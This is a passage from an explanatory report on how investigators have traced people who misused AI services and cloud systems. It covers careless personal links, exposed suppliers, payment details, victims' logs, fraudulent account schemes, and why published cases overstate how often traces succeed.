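In these cases, the most useful clue was a careless link to the person's real life. Thompson put her name in a web address, "Fiz" reportedly leaked his name on coding sites, and the ChatGPT user talked about his family. Unless Reed made a similar mistake, none of these cases offers a clear model for finding him.

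People who supply a service are also more exposed than those who only use it. The alleged suppliers in the Microsoft case needed public pages where customers could find their software, and some had rivals willing to inform on them, while the users could use aliases.

No public account of these cases reports that investigators identified anyone through a payment trail, even people who were selling access. Twitter and the Homeland Security agents both asked for payment or billing details, which may have helped in ways that were not made public. Anthropic was more explicit about the value of shared payment methods when it described the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts, but it was connecting accounts to each other as well as looking for names.

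Good records kept by the victim, or a host willing to act quickly, also helped. Microsoft and Capital One could start with their own logs, and GitHub took down Twitter's code the day it received the notice. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by voluntarily comparing evidence. A victim with no logs that has to wait for a distant reseller would be in a much weaker position.

False accounts can make a provider's customer records almost useless. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which Microsoft alleged that two people created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts, used them to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy, and sold the certificates to criminals distributing malware. An investigator checking the accounts one at a time could have found hundreds of supposed customers before recognising that they belonged to one scheme.

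### Why published cases overstate success

Investigators rarely publish accounts of failed traces. If a provider has deleted its logs, there may be no defendant to charge and no reason to unseal the warrant. A company that can't identify a leaker may also prefer to keep quiet.

Published cases can greatly overstate the success rate if successful traces are more likely to become public than failed ones. Suppose investigators attempt 100 traces and ten succeed. If eight of the successes and two of the 90 failures become public, the success rate among published cases is 80 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI misuse, so we can't use the published cases to estimate how likely the next trace is to succeed.

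Official announcements also emphasise the arrest more than the evidence that led to it. In the US Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, an official highlights Connor Moucka's arrest just six months after the breaches began. His crimes affected more than 165 organisations, and a case that large attracts far more investigators than the misuse of one small company's key, so six months may be a poor guide to how long an ordinary case would take.

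Some successful traces also stay secret, because courts seal warrants to protect continuing investigations and vendors close accounts without announcing it. OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts, well before *Forbes* found the first publicly known federal warrant for such data. The figures don't show how many of those accounts led investigators to the right person.
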